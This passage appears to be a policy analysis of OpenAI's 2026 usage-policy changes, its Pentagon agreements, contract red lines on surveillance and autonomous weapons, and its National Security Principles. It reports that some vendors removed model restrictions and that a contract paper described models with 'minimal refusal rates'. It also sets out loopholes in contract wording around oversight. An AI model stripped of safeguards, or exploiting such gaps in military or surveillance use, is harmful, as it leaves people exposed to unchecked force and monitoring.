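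The commitments on violence, weapons and mass surveillance did not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the previous one and found the same red-line principles and a "fundamentally unchanged" ranking of instructions. But OpenAI's description of what root rules are for now put less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on protecting private information and obeying the law, which Mowshowitz thought was a change for the worse. The change could matter in military work, where an action can be both lawful and physically harmful, but it does not by itself permit anything that a specific root rule forbids.

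OpenAI also added a note that the model should not get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. This is relevant to large planning systems, in which one AI agent may pass parts of a task to others.

### What changed on 20 November 2026

The new Usage Policies add law enforcement to the purposes that need OpenAI's approval, alongside national security and intelligence. Under the 2025 text, a police force could use ChatGPT to summarise witness statements without approval, provided it followed the privacy and human-review rules. The force now needs approval for this. The rule still depends on purpose, so a police force may not need approval to use ChatGPT for its holiday rota.

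OpenAI also widened the human-review rule from high-stakes "decisions" to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to services. The change suits AI agents, which can act without anyone making a separate decision. For example, if an agent sends a movement order to a unit, OpenAI no longer has to show that sending it was a decision.

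The biggest addition is a section called "OpenAI-approved use", which says that OpenAI may grant particular partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions" when an otherwise prohibited use would benefit society and has appropriate safeguards. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An approval covers only that partner, that use and the agreed conditions, and OpenAI may require written terms.

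Read literally, the 2025 text lifted only one restriction for an approved army, which still had to obey the weapons and privacy rules. The new section allows OpenAI to lift other restrictions too, but does not specify which. OpenAI could make an exception to let a defence ministry buy ammunition with the help of a model, or to let a partner build a defensive weapon. It could also decide never to waive the weapons rule.

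OpenAI requires approved national security and police customers to preserve human judgement and accountability over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force". They must also follow the bans in the National Security Principles on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal obligations or oversight. The reference to force suggests that OpenAI expects some approved uses to come close to combat, since it would have little reason to include this condition if it intended to approve only administrative uses.

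The revision may not change much for customers that already have a contract. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply, "including any express permissions". If an earlier contract expressly allows a use that the new policies prohibit, the customer can apparently continue that use.

Another new rule covers the kind of indirect access that the Pentagon gained through Microsoft in 2023. A platform now needs OpenAI's review and approval before it gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. This applies to a cloud service that resells access, but not to a contractor whose planning software only uses a model in the background, although the software's military purpose would still require approval. The Usage Policies do not explain how an approved reseller must check what its customers do.

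The remaining changes have less to do with governments. OpenAI detailed the ways customers may not use its models to help train substitutes for them, such as writing training data or scoring another model's answers. Its services agreement already banned developing competing models but allowed for exceptions. OpenAI also split the section on minors into one on sexual abuse and exploitation and another on teenagers' use of its products.

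### A military planning assistant under four texts

Suppose an army wants an assistant that reads reports and maps and drafts plans for moving a brigade and its food and fuel. An officer checks every plan before anyone acts on it. Later, the army asks for a version that also proposes targets. The table applies only the public rules, as they stood for a customer without a special contract.

| Text | Movement and supply plans | Proposing targets as well |
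|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Against the rules on the broad reading of "military and warfare"; debatable on the narrow one | Against the rules on either reading |
| January 2024 | Within the rules, with no approval needed | Probably against the rule on injuring others, though OpenAI could argue that the tool only advises |
| October 2025 | Against the rules unless OpenAI approves | Probably against the rule on weapons use, even with approval |
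| November 2026 | Against the rules unless OpenAI approves this army and this use | Probably needs an exception to the weapons rule, which OpenAI neither offers nor rules out; people must keep control over the use of force |

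## The 2026 Pentagon agreements and the National Security Principles

From February 2026, the Pentagon's use of OpenAI's models depended more on terms it had negotiated with the company than on the public Usage Policies. OpenAI published excerpts from one agreement, and a lawsuit later led to the release of other contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

### ChatGPT on GenAI.mil

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (9 February 2026) announced a custom version of ChatGPT for unclassified work on the Pentagon's internal AI platform. According to Semafor, the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept the deployment. OpenAI agreed to the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" but kept the standard model's safeguards, so ChatGPT could still refuse a request that the contract allowed. Google and xAI had accepted the same term and also removed some of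 their models' restrictions.

Model refusals are a weak limit on office work. OpenAI listed drafting and reviewing "procurement and contracting materials" among the tasks it expected ChatGPT to do. Its public rules prohibited weapons procurement, but a model is unlikely to refuse to edit a contract for artillery shells, and OpenAI had agreed to allow any lawful use.

The Pentagon took more than six months to launch the service. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) dates the launch to 31 August and reports that staff can use it with "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not classified. By then GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users, more than half of the department's workforce, according to Fortune (2026).

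### The agreement for classified networks

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, expanding the prototype award of June 2025. Its rival Anthropic had refused a similar deal because the Pentagon would not accept contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned that decision in August.

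OpenAI published three red lines the next day, along with what it called "the relevant language" from the contract. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The contract then adds limits that correspond to the red lines:

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording | What the wording leaves open |
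|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" | Monitoring that is subject to some constraint |
| No directing autonomous weapons | No use to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control" | Cases where no rule requires human control, or where a person shares in directing the weapon |
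| No high-stakes automated decisions | No taking over decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | Decisions for which no existing rule requires human approval |

The red lines have no exceptions, while the contract wording mostly repeats limits the Pentagon already had to follow. In a 12 May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI said the red lines "are included in our agreement". The published excerpt does not state them explicitly, though an unpublished clause may.

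### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The weapons clause depends heavily on Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It regulates these weapons but does not ban them.

Designers must make sure people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must test the weapon under realistic conditions and make sure it attacks only within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot keep to those limits, it must stop or prompt an operator for further input.

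Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need this review. Some supervised defensive systems are also exempt, such as one that protects a ship's crew by shooting down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities.

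The directive requires human "judgment", whereas OpenAI's contract refers to human "control". A commander who decides when and where to release an autonomous weapon has exercised judgment, even though nobody controls which target it then selects. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying over the phrase "appropriate levels" from its 2012 directive without clarifying it. If no other rule requires human control, OpenAI's weapons clause may rarely restrict a weapon that the Pentagon has approved.

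Sam Altman's announcement of the deal had a similar weakness. He wrote that the agreement reflected "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) described that as close to existing Pentagon policy.

### OpenAI's case for its safeguards

Critics concluded that the law was the only real limit. Biddle, for example, wrote that the deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal". OpenAI replied that the contract was only one of several protections.

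The first was technical. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud and not on "edge devices", such as a computer on board a drone. It argued that fully autonomous weapons would need edge deployment. A drone that loses its signal cannot use a model in a data centre, but a weapon with a working connection could still receive instructions from one. Bloomberg Government noted that cloud networks could run automated decision-making systems, although they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong.

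OpenAI also kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, which consists of the refusal training, classifiers and monitoring around its models. This control is OpenAI's best argument, because a classifier can block a request whatever the Pentagon's lawyers think of the request. It is less clear what would happen if OpenAI kept blocking something the contract allowed. Altman told staff that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to a CNBC report cited in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*.

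OpenAI also said that the Pentagon could not weaken the limits by changing the rules, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today". The published excerpt supports this best for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. The years attached to the statutes, such as 1947 for the National Security Act, are only the years Congress first passed them. The weapons clause refers to "Department policy" without a date, so under the published text a later Pentagon policy could plausibly apply, though OpenAI may have secured clearer wording elsewhere in the contract.

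Finally, OpenAI promised to keep staff with security clearances "in the loop". It could end the contract if the government broke the terms, though it did not expect this to happen.

### Surveillance and the March amendment

The contract lists Executive Order 12333 among the rules for handling private information. The 1981 order governs much of the intelligence that US agencies collect abroad, often without a court's approval. Agencies that intercept foreigners' messages also pick up messages from Americans, which officials call "incidental collection". An analyst could therefore use a model to search data that includes Americans' messages and still comply with the order. A president can also change the order without a vote in Congress.

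OpenAI announced an amendment on 2 March. Its leaders had been trying to calm employees, and The Information reported a surge in people uninstalling ChatGPT. Under the new wording, the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also accepted that this rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI said the department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement.

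The ban on using bought data was a substantial improvement because existing law was not enough to prevent the practice. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, had told a user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept found that this was wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

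Critics focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called "intentionally" a "get out of jail free card", because the department could describe surveillance of Americans as a side effect. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count compiling dossiers on private citizens as "surveillance". Carson co-founded a political group that favours AI safety regulation and receives some of its money from Anthropic. His example seems weaker after the amendment, since deliberately compiling a file on an American from bought data would be hard to distinguish from "tracking". Incidental collection is a more serious gap than the one Carson described.

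Carson also doubted that the contract excluded the NSA. The two clauses OpenAI published do not mention intelligence agencies. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept that OpenAI could settle such questions only by releasing the contract.

Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from her robotics role at OpenAI because she thought the company had announced the deal before properly defining the guardrails. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026).

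### The drone-swarm contest

OpenAI was already involved in a project that tests these distinctions. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had chosen a team led by Applied Intuition to compete in a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. OpenAI's models would translate spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI told Bloomberg that this was consistent with its usage policies.

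If the drones are armed, the project is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the red line, because a model that passes an officer's orders to a swarm is part of how the officer directs it. The contract wording is easier to satisfy, because the model does not "independently" direct anything if a person gives each command. To comply with its public weapons rule, OpenAI must treat the translation as separate from the weapon. That distinction is slight, since a mistranslated command could send drones to attack the wrong place.

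The contest was separate from the classified-network agreement, so the agreement's terms may not apply to it. But OpenAI's answer suggests that it interprets its weapons rule narrowly when a person makes the decision and its model only relays it.

### The contract papers released to The Intercept

In September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept is critical of OpenAI and has been suing it since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT, but the papers came from the government.

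One document, labelled version P00003, described "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The work it required from OpenAI included testing and refining these models. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded version of P00003 that day.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had rejected the phrase in an early draft and had "never agreed" to it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the words did not appear in "any active" contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of the papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation.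 Days later, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and promised the correct one, with no definite date. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the government had released it.

OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be true, since agencies sometimes release the wrong file. The final text would settle the matter. The 27 February version has the same heading about testing Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it.

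The government also redacted an entire section called "System Oversight", according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the comparison means little because the government had not yet produced those companies' classified-network agreements.

OpenAI had described its embedded staff as a safeguard, telling Amnesty that they would "provide oversight". Under a visible clause, its engineers will also help government employees set up and use the system, and can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. They may do both jobs, but an engineer whose main task is to make the system useful to a command is in an awkward position to object to how the command uses it.

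### The uses that the National Security Principles rule out

OpenAI published its National Security Principles on 8 July 2026. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), applies them to current and future national security and police work, including the existing Pentagon agreement. In the document itself, OpenAI declines to support four kinds of use:

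- **Mass domestic surveillance.** This covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection, analysis or monitoring of people within a government's jurisdiction. OpenAI also rules out domestic uses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights and fabricating evidence.
- **High-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability.** For example, a system may not determine by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest.
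- **Use of force without appropriate human judgment and accountability.**
- **Evading the law or oversight.** This includes helping to commit war crimes or bypassing audits and approval requirements.

The surveillance rule also protects foreign visitors and residents, which makes it broader than the March amendment. But it is narrower in that it allows surveillance that a government has authorised and placed some constraints on. The Pentagon must also meet the terms of its contract, but another government's contract might not have a similar clause.

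### "Appropriate human judgment"

The test for the use of force closely resembles Directive 3000.09. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's national security lead, had already endorsed "appropriate human judgment" at a conference in the spring, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). She thought AI could affect everything from paperwork to targeting, "potentially revolutionizing the targeting cycle", but warned that no language model was foolproof.

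The Principles require people to make informed decisions about the conditions of use, including the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but not to approve each action. OpenAI adds that judgement must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and that reviewers might defer to a system or lack time to assess its output. This standard is stricter than the bare requirement for "human review" in its October 2025 policies.

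Suppose a commander sends armed drones to destroy any enemy tank inside a ten-kilometre square for the next two hours, and OpenAI's model chooses which tanks to attack. The use could pass the test in the Principles because the commander has set the target type, area and duration. Under Directive 3000.09, the system would be an autonomous weapon because the operator has chosen a class of target rather than a specific group, and it would normally need senior review. The February red line, read literally, forbids the model's role, and so does the weapons rule in the Usage Policies unless OpenAI grants an exception.

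OpenAI calls the February restrictions "consistent with" the Principles. They are consistent in that a contract can be stricter than the Principles require. But the Principles do not repeat the flat ban on directing autonomous weapons, so OpenAI could agree to looser terms with another partner. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mistakenly attributes that ban to the July Principles instead of the February agreement.

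OpenAI also states that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed". It says systems that automate much of the targeting process need "heightened scrutiny", and reviewers should consider how close the system is to the use of force. The January 2024 rules were unclear about how close a tool had to be to an injury before OpenAI prohibited it. The Principles make closeness a factor but set no threshold.

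The Principles also do not exclude "offensive and defensive military operations". OpenAI argues that the same capability can be offensive or defensive, depending on its purpose and context. This is reasonable, but it undercuts the assurance OpenAI's leaders had given employees that the Anduril partnership involved only defensive systems.

### Who applies the Principles

OpenAI promises "a set process" for reviewing proposals and expects its decisions to build up "case law". Courts usually publish their reasoning, so people can predict how a judge will treat the next case. OpenAI says it will share its precedents "with the company", subject to legal and security obligations, but does not promise to publish them. Customers and critics may therefore know the test without knowing how OpenAI has applied it.

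The Principles do not name the people who make the decisions. David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the drafting. Sarah Yager joined in June 2026 as OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead. A reposted advertisement for the job, *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)*, lists developing decision criteria and putting governance of high-risk national security uses into practice, but does not mention a power to veto a deal.

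Yager had worried that the job might be a branding exercise, according to *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026). Since joining, she has brought in international experts to test the models with high-stakes prompts, including some about the laws of war, and engineers have adjusted the models in response. She said that what the military might do with AI in targeting "keeps me up at night".

Other senior staff come from the Pentagon. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives. Broadband Breakfast credits her in a headline with leading the company's limits on military AI, but its article doesn't mention that role. In November, OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, to advise on national security modernisation. Their experience should help OpenAI understand what armed forces want, but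 it could also make the company more sympathetic to military requests.

On 18 August, OpenAI started a programme to help public bodies oversee governments' use of AI. The programme, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), offers them $5 million in training, technical support and product credits. OpenAI will also help test tools that let authorised reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and other records behind a decision made with AI. These tools could help because an inspector cannot check thousands of automated steps by hand.

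The sum is small compared with a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million, and overseers who accept the credits will partly depend on the company whose models they may need to examine. OpenAI says that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it". In February, however, it had said it could "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting the red lines. A supplier can check compliance with its own contract without supervising a government, but someone still has to detect breaches. Under the new programme, the public bodies will keep the evidence and findings, which only authorised officials will be able to see.
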